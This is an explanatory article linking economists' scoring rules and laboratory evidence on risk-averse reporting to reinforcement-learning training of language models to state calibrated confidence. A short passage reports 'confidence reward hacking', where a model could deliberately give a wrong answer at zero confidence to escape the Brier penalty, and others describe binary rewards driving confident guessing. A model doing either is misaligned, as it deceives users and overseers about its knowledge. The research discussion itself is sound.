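# What the economics of belief elicitation teaches about training AI models to report uncertainty honestly

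## Scoring rules and training models to state their confidence

Belief elicitation is the practice, common in experimental economics, of asking people how probable they think an event is and paying them by a formula that compares their report with what happens. The best-known formulas date from the early 1950s, and one of them first appeared in a meteorology journal as a way to grade weather forecasts. Since about 2024, AI researchers have used the same formulas to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to attach a probability to what they write. They compute the model's reward from that probability much as an economist computes a volunteer's pay. Economists know a good deal about when people paid this way report honestly, and some of that knowledge may apply to models.

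### What a reward for correct answers teaches

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

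OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. Guessing a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance has none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved more generally, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. Their proof is that abstaining always scores 0, but some answer is correct, so at least one answer has a better than zero chance of scoring 1.

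Their measurements on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that this grading can hide a large difference in error rates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer the rest. o4-mini still ranks higher on accuracy. When the researchers added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. So the original gap in accuracy reflected a difference in willingness to guess and was weak evidence of which model knew more.

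Models trained with the usual reward not only guess but also sound sure of their guesses, though the reward contributes to this second problem less directly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, write any reward of this kind as two functions of the stated confidence, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Under the usual reward, both functions are constant. A lucky guess gets the same reward at 99% confidence as at 30%, so training does nothing to correct overstated confidence.

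Rewarding a model only for correct answers also pushes it towards certainty. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and the model answers A a fraction q of the time and B otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards answering A every time, even though A has only a 60% chance of being right. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also concludes that a model trained on this objective should be overconfident.

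### Paying for a probability

Economists also need people to report their beliefs honestly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A generous proposer may be kind or may simply expect a low offer to be rejected, and experimenters can't tell which from the offer alone. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) surveys the methods economists have developed to measure such beliefs. Experimenters typically ask for a numerical probability and pay people for their answers. The approach goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure beliefs by offering people bets.

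A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability r and the actual outcome into a payment. If the reporter's true belief is p, the rule is proper when reporting r = p gives the highest expected payment, calculated using p, and strictly proper when every other report gives a lower one. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same for every report and so gives the reporter no reason to be truthful.

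The Brier score, or quadratic rule, penalises the squared gap between the report and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty is (1 − r)² in the first case and r² in the second. The expected penalty is then

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to r is 2(r − p), which is negative when r is below p, zero at r = p and positive above it, so the truthful report has the lowest expected penalty. The expected penalty can also be written as p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where the first term is uncertainty that no report can remove and the second is the extra expected penalty from misreporting.

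The logarithmic rule pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Both are negative, so this rule also works as a penalty. Setting the derivative of the expected payment to zero gives p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which again holds only at r = p.

Take a reporter who believes that an event has probability 0.75.

| Report | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it does not | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
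|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | unlimited |

If the true probability of an event is 0.75, reports of 0.5 and 1 have the same expected Brier score, because both are 0.25 from the truth. The logarithmic rule penalizes the report of 1 far more, because its penalty has no limit when an outcome occurs that the reporter called impossible. In practice, anyone using the rule has to cap the penalty, and as Schlag and colleagues note, the rule is then no longer strictly proper.

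The squaring in the Brier score is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, the expected penalties for the three reports would be 0.375, 0.5 and 0.25, and the reporter would do best to claim certainty, as in the 60:40 problem.

### Forecasts and confidence in an answer

Researchers apply these rules to two similar tasks. In the first, the model forecasts an outside event. For example, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had a model predict whether disabling a given gene would strongly affect a cell, and used the logarithmic rule to reward it once the laboratory result was known. In the second, the model answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be correct. Bereket and Leskovec point out that the second task can be treated as a case of the first, where the event is that the answer is correct.

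The fit is imperfect because the model writes the answer that it then rates, whereas a gene's effect on a cell does not depend on the model. The "true probability" also changes meaning. Once the model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so the 0.75 describes how often the model is right when it is in that state of knowledge.

Nobody can observe that frequency for a single question, which is one reason to use reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary supervised training would need someone to construct an estimate of the right confidence for the model to copy. A scoring rule can be applied knowing only whether the answer was right. Where the correct label is known and the model outputs its probabilities directly, *Narrow Decision Models* skips reinforcement learning and uses the scoring rule itself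 as the training objective. This has the same optimum but avoids sampling noise.

### Calibration, accuracy and telling right from wrong

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated model's claims at 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

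Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it does not determine calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly, states 0% confidence each time, and so has a calibration error of zero. A model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error.

A third quality is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. The standard measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

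In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy, calibration error and AUROC for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Training with a reward for correctness alone raised accuracy on such questions from 39.7% to 63.0%. It also reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, although the paper's summary says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. But 0.37 is also the share of questions that the trained model got wrong, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A model that claimed near-certainty about every answer would produce the same figures, so calibration error probably fell because the model got more answers right, not because it became better at judging them. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

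The same experiment shows that confidence scores can separate correct answers from incorrect ones and still be poorly calibrated. When the researchers measured confidence by the probabilities that the trained model assigned to the words of its answer, AUROC was 0.72, the best of any method they tried on those questions, but calibration error was 0.36. A model trained with a Brier term added to the reward for correctness had an AUROC of 0.69, a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%.

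*RL-ARC* (2026) presents the Brier score as a measure of both accuracy and calibration, but the rearranged formula above shows that this is only partly true. The term (r − p)² measures miscalibration. The term p(1 − p) shrinks equally whether answers get closer to certainly right or certainly wrong, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

### One step of training

A language model generates text partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different outputs. In a training step, the program samples several outputs for a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

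Suppose that four outputs from a model forecast the same event at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the event happens. Their Brier rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.49, with an average of −0.21. The forecast of 0.9 scores 0.20 above the average and the forecast of 0.7 scores 0.12 above it, so this training step favours the most confident forecast. If the event had not happened, 0.9 would have scored 0.40 below the average and 0.7 only 0.08 below. If events of this kind happen three times in four, the average advantage is 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.07 for 0.7. The forecast closest to the true frequency does best on average, so the rule rewards honesty over many questions but not at any single step. The model doesn't need to want the reward or understand the rule for this to happen.

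Policy gradient methods make each sampled output more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, and less likely if its reward falls short. The difference between reward and baseline is called the output's advantage. The "policy" is the model's probabilities of producing each output, and the gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises expected reward fastest. The algorithm estimates this gradient from the sampled outputs and their advantages.

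Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and uses the average reward of the outputs sampled for the same prompt, as in the example above. The original experiments sampled 64 outputs per question. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this step can itself encourage overconfidence.

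### What truthful reporting assumes

The proof that reporting r = p is best relies on four conditions, and at least one of them doesn't hold in each of the known failures from laboratory experiments and model training.

The reporter must be risk neutral, caring only about the average payment. Schlag and colleagues call this perhaps the strongest of the assumptions, since most people in experiments behave as if they were risk averse. A risk-averse person paid by the quadratic rule does better by moving their reports towards the middle, which makes the payment vary less across outcomes. A plain policy gradient optimizes average reward, so it meets the condition unless the algorithm reshapes the rewards before averaging them.

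The reporter must also have no other stake in the event. A risk-averse farmer who will lose a crop in a drought has reason to overstate the chance of drought, because the forecasting payment then works as insurance. The lost crop doesn't affect what a risk-neutral farmer reports, because the expected loss is the same whatever the report.

That last argument fails when the reporter can influence the event, as a model can when it rates its own answer. Under the Brier score alone, an honest attempt with a 0.75 chance of success receives an average penalty of 0.1875, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence receives none. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevented it by generating the answer first and holding it fixed while training only the confidence.

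Finally, the proof covers only payment for a single report. Someone who receives one payment for several reports can hedge between them, as an investor spreads money over several shares, so the reports that are best together may not be the ones that are best individually. Training can easily break this condition, because a long answer may carry a separate confidence for every sentence.

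## When theory says a truthful report stops being the best report

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function u(x), the value the person places on receiving x. They assume that the person chooses the report with the highest average utility. If u is a straight line, that report also has the highest average payment. A risk-averse person's u flattens as x grows, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Economists call the slope of u marginal utility and write it as u′.

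Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy showed in 1970 that risk-averse forecasters have reason to misreport. Most later work examined one scoring rule and one utility function at a time. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) covered all proper scoring rules for a yes/no event and all risk-averse utility functions. They also considered reporters who have an outside stake in the event or can place side bets on it, but assumed that the reporter cannot influence the event.

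### The response function

Every strictly proper rule for a yes/no event comes from a convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. For a report r, the rule pays

S₁(r) = g(r) + (1 − r)g′(r) if the event happens,

S₀(r) = g(r) − r g′(r) if it does not.

A reporter with belief p therefore expects g(r) + (p − r)g′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to the graph of g at r. Each tangent lies below the graph except where it touches, so the expected payment is highest at r = p. The quadratic rule, which pays 1 minus the Brier penalty, has g(r) = 1 − r + r². The logarithmic rule has g(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

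Now suppose the reporter raises r slightly. The payment rises in proportion to (1 − r)g″(r) if the event happens and falls in proportion to r g″(r) if it does not. Proper rules differ in g″, which sets how much money is at issue, but the ratio of gain to loss is (1 − r) to r under all of them. At the best report, a further small change brings no benefit, so the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss:

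p(1 − r)u′(S₁) = (1 − p)r u′(S₀).

The solution for each p is the response function, R(p). In terms of odds, it satisfies

R/(1 − R) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S₁)/u′(S₀).

So the reported odds are the believed odds multiplied by a ratio of marginal utilities. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) derive a version for any number of outcomes. The reporter multiplies each believed probability by the marginal utility of money in that outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

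### Why risk aversion moves reports towards one half

When p is above 1/2, an honest report pays more if the event happens than if it does not. An extra dollar is then worth less to a risk-averse reporter if the event happens, so the ratio of marginal utilities is below 1 and the best report is below p. The best report stays above 1/2, because the two payments are equal at 1/2 and risk aversion gives no reason to go that low. When p is below 1/2, the same reasoning makes reports too high. The reporter is honest only when p is 0, 1/2 or 1. At any other belief, a more risk-averse reporter gives a report closer to 1/2. R(p) still rises with p, so a higher report still means a higher belief.

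Take a reporter with u(x) = √x, a belief of 0.75 and payment by the quadratic rule. Marginal utility is proportional to 1/√x, so the condition becomes

r/(1 − r) = 3 × √[(1 − r²)/(2r − r²)],

which gives r ≈ 0.69. An honest report would pay 0.94 if the event happened and 0.44 if it did not. The report of 0.69 pays 0.91 or 0.52. The reporter gives up only 0.003 in average payment and narrows the gap between the outcomes from 0.50 to 0.39. Near the truth, this trade is always attractive, because the average loss is the square of the misreport while the gap shrinks in direct proportion to it. Even slight risk aversion therefore produces some misreporting.

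*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses the same belief with payments out of 100. An honest report pays 93.75 or 43.75, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 for certain, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75. The square-root reporter values the gamble from reporting honestly as much as a certain 79.5, and so prefers it to reporting 0.5. Someone with u(x) = −1/x values the gamble at only 72.9 and would rather report 0.5 than the truth. That person's best report, though, is about 0.615, because a small move from 0.5 toward the true belief raises the average payment and adds very little risk.

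With three or more outcomes, risk aversion can push a report past an even split. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give the example of a forecaster who has beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 and the utility function −e⁻ˣ, and is scored by a logarithmic rule. The best reports are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, or about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51, so the first moves from below one third to above it. In general, risk aversion brings the ratio between any two unequal probabilities closer to 1.

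The theory fixes the direction of the bias but not its size, which depends on how much the utility function bends over the range of possible payments. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, recounts a calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a forecaster with a belief of 0.9 reports only 0.64. The square-root reporter with the same belief would report 0.83. In Bickel's own calculations, which assume exponential utility, the deviations are minor in many situations and smallest under the logarithmic rule.

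Armantier and Treich note that the bias reverses for a person who enjoys risk, whose utility function gets steeper. Reports then move towards 0 and 1, which makes them overconfident. With u(x) = x² and the quadratic rule, the best report is 3p − 1 for beliefs between 1/3 and 2/3, so a belief of 0.6 becomes a report of 0.8. Above 2/3, the best report is always 1, so a reader can't tell a belief of 0.7 from one of 0.95.

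### Larger and smaller payments

Experimenters often pay small amounts in the hope that people will not be risk averse over them, but Armantier and Treich show that this may not work. Scaling up every payment by the same factor makes the reporter richer whatever happens, which may make them more willing to take risks, but it also widens the gap between the possible payments. The net effect depends on relative risk aversion, −x u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how much a person dislikes gambling a given share of what they have.

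If relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, as it is with the square-root function, the size of the payments does not affect the report. The ratio of the marginal utilities at two payments stays the same when both payments grow tenfold, so the reporter with a belief of 0.75 reports 0.69 whether the top payment is a cent or a million dollars.

If relative risk aversion increases with wealth, larger payments increase the bias. Armantier and Treich illustrate this with the utility function u(x) = −(2 − x)², whose marginal utility falls steadily to zero at a payment of 2. A reporter with this utility function and a belief of 0.75 reports 0.69 under the basic quadratic rule, and doubling the payments lowers the report to 0.59.

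Larger payments reduce the bias when relative risk aversion decreases with wealth. If the square-root reporter must hand over a fixed 0.25 from their earnings, the best report is 0.67. It rises to 0.69 if all payments are ten times as large, because the fixed deduction then hardly matters.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, find that reports approach the truth as payments approach zero, if the reporter has no other stake in the event. Armantier and Treich's result on payment size differs because it assumes that the reporter has no other money, so even a tiny payment is everything the reporter has. If the square-root reporter starts with savings equal to the top payment, the report rises from 0.69 to 0.72, and with savings ten times as large it is nearly 0.75. A fixed fee for taking part has the same effect as savings.

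Tiny payments should therefore work on people who think of them as additions to their total wealth, but not necessarily on people who judge each payment by itself. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people were significantly risk averse even over small gambles, which is hard to explain if they were thinking about their total wealth.

Repetition might also help. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, point out that someone who makes many reports and cares only about final wealth should behave almost as if risk neutral, because good and bad luck average out. They add, however, that other experiments cast doubt on whether people do.

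### A stake in the event

Suppose the reporter also receives a bonus Δ if the event happens, whatever they report. For a risk-averse reporter, the bonus lowers the marginal utility of money in that outcome, so they report a lower probability to shift some of the scoring payment to the other outcome. A loss when the event happens has the opposite effect, which is why the farmer worried about drought overstates its chance.

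Without a bonus, the honest report of 1/2 is best because it makes the two payments equal. With a bonus, the reporter's total income is equal across outcomes at a different report, where

Δ + S₁(r) = S₀(r).

Under the quadratic rule, S₀(r) − S₁(r) = 1 − 2r, so a reporter who gets a bonus of Δ if the event happens has the same income either way when r = (1 − Δ)/2. For a bonus of 1/2, this report is 1/4. It pays 0.4375 plus the 0.5 bonus if the event happens and 0.9375 if it does not, so the total is the same. Reporters with a belief of exactly 1/4 will report it honestly, however risk averse they are. Risk-averse reporters with any other belief will report a number too close to 1/4. With a bonus of 1, the point of equal income is 0, so risk-averse reporters with beliefs between 0 and 1 all report too low a number.

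The table gives the best reports for the square-root reporter.

| Belief | No bonus | Bonus of 1/2 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

These shifts are modest, but they can be much larger for other reporters. The reporter with u(x) = −(2 − x)² also reports 0.69 at a belief of 0.75 when there is no bonus. With a bonus of 1, the same reporter drops to 0.44, calling a likely event unlikely. An experimenter who had seen only the two reports of 0.69 could not have predicted that the bonus would affect the two reporters so differently.

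Correcting for a stake requires knowing both its size and the reporter's utility function. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 theorem by Karni and Safra that no experiment can recover unbiased beliefs if the experimenter does not observe the stakes, even if the utility function is observable.

### A bet on the side

A reporter may also be able to bet on the event. In Armantier and Treich's model, the reporter has some money to bet. Each unit bet earns a net k if the event happens and is lost if it does not. The bet breaks even on average when the event's probability is 1/(1 + k), which is 1/2 for a double-or-nothing bet.

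There is now a range of beliefs over which the report does not change at all. The condition for the best bet is

p k u′(W₁) = (1 − p)u′(W₀),

where W₁ and W₀ are the reporter's total income in the two outcomes. The condition for the best report is

p(1 − r)u′(W₁) = (1 − p)r u′(W₀).

Dividing the second by the first gives (1 − r)/k = r, or r = 1/(1 + k). The belief p and the utility function both drop out. As long as the reporter bets some of the available money but not all of it, the report equals the bet's break-even probability.

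Suppose, for example, that someone believes an event has a 0.75 chance of happening and can also place a double-or-nothing bet on it. An honest report of 0.75 pays 0.9375 if the event happens and 0.4375 if it does not. A report of 0.5 pays 0.75 in both cases. Adding a bet of 0.25 to that report brings the total to 1 if the event happens and 0.5 if it does not, which is 0.0625 more than honesty pays in either case. The scoring rule and the bet both move money between the two outcomes, but the bet does it on better terms, so the reporter acts on the belief through the bet and uses the scoring rule to collect a safe payment.

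Armantier and Treich plot the reports of someone with utility u(x) = −(2 − x)² who can also place a double-or-nothing bet of up to 0.5. At beliefs below 0.5, this reporter bets nothing. From 0.5 to about 0.83, the bet grows with the belief but the report stays at 0.5, so the report doesn't show where in that range the belief lies. Above about 0.83, the reporter is already betting the full 0.5, and the report starts to rise again. It remains far too low, because a winning bet of 0.5 returns 1 and so acts like a bonus of 1. A belief of 0.9 leads to a report of 0.56, compared with 0.84 without the betting money.

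The scoring payment distorts the bet too. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and the bet returns four times the stake, so it breaks even at a belief of 0.25. The same reporter starts betting at a belief of only 0.17, even though the bet loses money on average. A low report pays more if the event does not happen, and the bet insures against the event happening. An economist who inferred the reporter's belief from the bet instead of the report would also get it wrong.

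### What changes for a reporter who maximises expected reward

In 1988, Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler stated the no-stake condition, which requires that nothing in the reporter's fortune depend on whether the event happens, apart from the payment for the report. Bonuses and side bets violate this condition. Kadane and colleagues compare scoring rules with a lottery procedure, which finds the probability at which the reporter values a chance of winning a prize as much as receiving the same prize if the event happens.

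| Utility function | Other stake in the event | Best report under a scoring rule | Best report under the lottery procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | None or some | Truthful | Truthful |
| Curved | None | Generally not truthful, but approaches the truth as payments approach zero | Truthful |
| Curved | Some | May differ from the truth | May differ from the truth |

Scoring rules are truthful for risk-neutral people even when the no-stake condition fails, but the condition alone does not make them truthful for people with curved utility. With a straight-line utility function, marginal utility is the same in both outcomes, so the ratio in the response function is 1 and R(p) = p. Multiplying the payments by ten multiplies the expected payment of every report by ten, so the best report stays the same. A bonus adds pΔ to the expected payment, and a bet of size b adds b[pk − (1 − p)].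 Neither depends on the report r, so neither changes which report is best. A risk-neutral reporter bets the maximum when p is above the break-even probability and nothing when it is below, and reports p either way. Reporting 0.5 and betting more does not help, because at a belief of 0.75 this reporter has already bet the maximum.

A straight-line utility function does not guarantee that the truthful report is best if the reporter departs from maximising expected reward in some other way. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, describe a model in which people replace probabilities with decision weights, for example by treating a 90% chance as if it were 80%. Such a person would report 0.8 under the quadratic rule even if they were not risk averse. Armantier and Treich show that disliking uncertainty about the probability itself (ambiguity) also moves reports towards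 1/2, even when u is a straight line. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009) describes proper scoring rules in their traditional use as valid only for people who maximise expected value.

Under a plain policy gradient, the best report doesn't depend on the scale of the reward or on a bonus for an event outside the model's control. But if the training algorithm first applies a curved function to the rewards, that function replaces u in the response function. If a model's answers to some class of questions are right 75% of the time, training on the square root of the quadratic payment would favour a stated confidence of 69%, and training on its square would favour 100%.

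## How people's reports were distorted in the laboratory

Armantier and Treich measured how large the predicted biases are in practice. They ran their experiment in June 2009 with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. They chose the city partly because a favourable exchange rate let them offer sums large enough for risk aversion to matter.

### Thirty dice events in Ouagadougou

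Each participant considered 30 events that depended on one roll of two ten-sided dice, such as the roll producing a number from 1 to 25. The dice were fair, so the economists knew every event's true probability. Participants picked one of 149 rows in a payment table for each event and were never asked to state a probability. Each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it did not. Row 30, for example, listed 1,440 CFA francs and 3,840 francs, the same payments that a quadratic rule with a top payment of 4,000 francs (about $9) gives for a report of 20%. At the end, the experimenter drew one of the 30 events, rolled the dice once and paid everyone in the room according to the row they had chosen for that event.

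The events came in three sets of ten, each with the same probabilities, from 3% to 90%. In the first set, the dice gave the two digits of a number from 1 to 100, so the percentage chance that the number fell in a range equaled the range's length. In the second, participants had to work out probabilities for the sum of the dice. In the third, a coin toss decided which of two ranges counted.

Between 41 and 48 people took part in each of seven versions. The control version worked as above. A second group faced payments ten times as large, with a top payment slightly above a graduate's average monthly starting salary. A third group saw the same tenfold table but knew they would receive 3,000 francs whatever they chose. Two more groups received a bonus if the event happened, 2,000 francs in one group and 8,000 in the other. The last two groups had 2,000 francs they could bet on the event, and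 a winning bet returned twice the amount bet in one group and four times in the other.

For each version, Armantier and Treich fitted a curve that relates reports to true probabilities. Each curve is defined by the point where the report equals the true probability and the slope at that point. Honest reporting would give a slope of 1, while a slope near 0 would mean that people gave nearly the same report for every event. The table shows their estimates for the first and simplest set of events, along with the reports that the curves imply for two of them.

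| Version | Slope | Report equals truth at | Report for a 25% event | Report for a 90% event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.74 | 48% | 31% | 84% |
| Tenfold payments | 0.29 | 50% | 43% | 67% |
| Imaginary payments | 0.90 | 50% | 27% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 0.62 | 43% | 32% | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | 0.52 | 39% | 32% | 74% |
| Bet returning double | 0.54 | 49% | 36% | 78% |
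| Bet returning fourfold | 0.50 | 40% | 33% | 73% |

Reports in the control version were too close to 50%, as risk aversion predicts. They were also very close to those of the square-root reporter, who reports 31% at a belief of 25% and 83% at a belief of 90%. But participants gave different reports when all payments were ten times as large, which the square-root reporter would not do.

### Larger payments and imaginary ones

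With tenfold payments, participants reported about 67% for an event with a 90% chance. Their reports differed significantly from the control group's for 24 of the 30 events. They also made almost no reports below 6.7% or above 93.3%, averaging 0.02 per person, compared with about one in the control group. An honest person would have reported below 6.7% for two of the ten simple events, which had chances of 3% and 5%.

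Armantier and Treich conclude that their participants' relative risk aversion increased with the size of the payments. If so, an experimenter who raises the payments to make people take the task seriously also gives them more reason to choose safer reports.

The group with imaginary payments saw the same table as the tenfold group, yet its slope of 0.90 is within two standard errors of honest reporting. It is therefore unlikely that the tenfold group simply misunderstood the table.

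However, unpaid reports were noisier. The standard deviation of the errors around the fitted curve was 13 percentage points, compared with 11 in the control group and 10 with tenfold payments. On average, unpaid participants put neighbouring events in the wrong order in 6.4 of 27 comparisons, against 4.2 in the control group, and put 2.9 of the 30 events on the wrong side of 50%, against 1.9. The evidence that unpaid participants were less biased than the control group is also weaker than the evidence about tenfold payments, since the two groups' reports differed significantly for only 10 of the 30 events.

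The extra noise matters more to someone using a single report than to someone averaging many. For a simple event with a 70% chance, the estimates of bias and noise together imply a typical error of about 12 points with modest payments (the control group), 14 with no payment and 17 with tenfold payments. A single report was therefore slightly more accurate with modest payment than with none. Averaging many people's reports removes most of the noise but leaves the bias, so the unpaid reports were better for averaging.

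Other studies have had mixed results on whether paying people for accuracy improves their reports. Gächter and Renner studied public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, and found that players' beliefs were significantly more accurate when they earned money for accuracy. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman in which people had to put effort into learning before they made predictions. Those paid a flat fee worked as hard and predicted as accurately as those paid by a quadratic rule.

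Payment could help more in tasks like these than in the dice experiment, where anyone who could do the arithmetic knew the chances. Payment could do little to improve beliefs there, but it could still distort the reports. In a public goods game, people have to work out what others will do, and money may encourage them to think harder. But this doesn't explain the result from Sonnemans and Offerman, whose task also took effort.

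Paying people to state their beliefs can also change the behaviour that the beliefs are about. In an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox that Schotter and Trevino summarise, people who stated beliefs without payment played a game in much the same way as people who stated none, but people paid for their stated beliefs under a quadratic scoring rule played it differently.

### Bonuses and side bets

In theory, risk-averse people's reports should have matched the true probability at 25% with a 2,000-franc bonus, and should all have been too low with an 8,000-franc bonus. In practice, their reports matched the true probability at 43% and 39%, respectively.

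The bonuses mainly affected reports of likely events. For a simple event with a 90% chance, the larger bonus lowered participants' reports from about 84% to 74%. The square-root reporter's would fall less, from 83% to 77%. For an event with a 25% chance, that reporter would go from 31% to 18%, but participants stayed at about 32%. Using the theory to correct for the bonus would therefore have made the reports of unlikely events worse. The larger bonus also nearly doubled the number of events that people put on the wrong side of 50%, from 1.9 to 3.7 out of 30.

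A participant who bet all 2,000 francs at fourfold returns would collect 8,000 francs if the event happened, the same as the larger bonus. Reports for the 90% event were almost the same with the fourfold bet as with the larger bonus. Reports also became less sensitive to the true probability, but Armantier and Treich did not find the predicted range over which reports stay constant. With fourfold bets, reports matched the true probability when it was 40%, above the bet's break-even probability of 25%.

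The bets also departed from theory. On average, people bet something even on very unlikely events and kept something back on very likely ones. But as the theory predicts, the more people bet on an event, the more biased their reports of its probability were.

### Errors that risk aversion does not explain

The three sets of events had identical probabilities, so a person who calculated correctly would have treated them alike, however risk averse they were. But in the control group, the slope was 0.74 for the simple events, 0.56 for those with a coin toss and 0.49 for sums of dice. The implied report for a 90% event was 84% for the simple events, 79% for those with a coin toss and 76% for sums of dice.

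Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat hard-to-calculate probabilities as uncertain, and that ambiguity aversion then moves their reports further towards one half. The unpaid group gives some reason to doubt this. Its slope also fell, from 0.90 for simple events to 0.72 with the coin toss and 0.71 for sums, although these participants' choices could not affect their earnings. They may have imagined the payments vividly enough to worry about them, but difficulty with the arithmetic is a simpler explanation. People in the control group made 1.7 ordering errors on sums and 1.1 on simple events, and someone who can't work out the answer may well pick a row near the middle. If so, these reports reflect mistaken beliefs, and a payment rule that removed the effect of risk aversion would not correct them.

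Risk aversion may not be the main cause of the bias in the control version. The economists inferred risk aversion from the same reports it is supposed to explain, without measuring anyone's utility function separately. People may use decision weights in place of probabilities, and this could produce the same pattern. The fitted curve is a rearranged version of a formula that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998 to describe such weights.

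Decision weights alone can't explain why reports changed with the size of the payments or with a bonus, because someone with these weights and a linear utility function would give the same report in all the paid versions. The differences between versions are therefore good evidence that money distorted the reports, but the cause of the bias within the control version remains unclear.

The participants also had no chance to learn from their earnings. They took a comprehension test, made 30 choices from a printed table and saw a single outcome after the last one. When they hedged, they looked at the payments in advance and chose a safer row. The scoring rule affects a language model in training through thousands of rewards for reports it has already made, and the experiment doesn't test whether such rewards produce the same distortions.

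### Hedging between a game and a guess

In Ouagadougou, the task explicitly included a chance to bet. Experimenters often create such chances unintentionally by paying people both for how they play a game and for predicting what other players will do. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people take advantage of this.

Their first experiment, in London, used a version of the prisoner's dilemma. If the first player defected, both players earned 10 units. If the first player cooperated, the second could either cooperate, which earned them 14 each, or defect, which earned the first player 7 and the second 17. Everyone decided what to do as second player, then guessed how many of the nine others had cooperated in that role, and then decided what to do as first player. A quadratic rule set the payment for the guess. A person who cooperated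 as first player risked earning 7 instead of 10, but could offset part of that loss by guessing that few others had cooperated.

Thirty people received the payments for both the game and the guess. Another 30 received only one of the two payments, chosen at random and converted into pounds at double the rate, so they had nothing to hedge. If the first group had hedged, more of them would have cooperated as first player, or those who cooperated would have made lower guesses. Sixteen people cooperated in the first group and 17 in the second, and their average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18. Eight people in the first group said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce risk within the guessing task, but nobody mentioned using the guess to insure against a poor result in the game.

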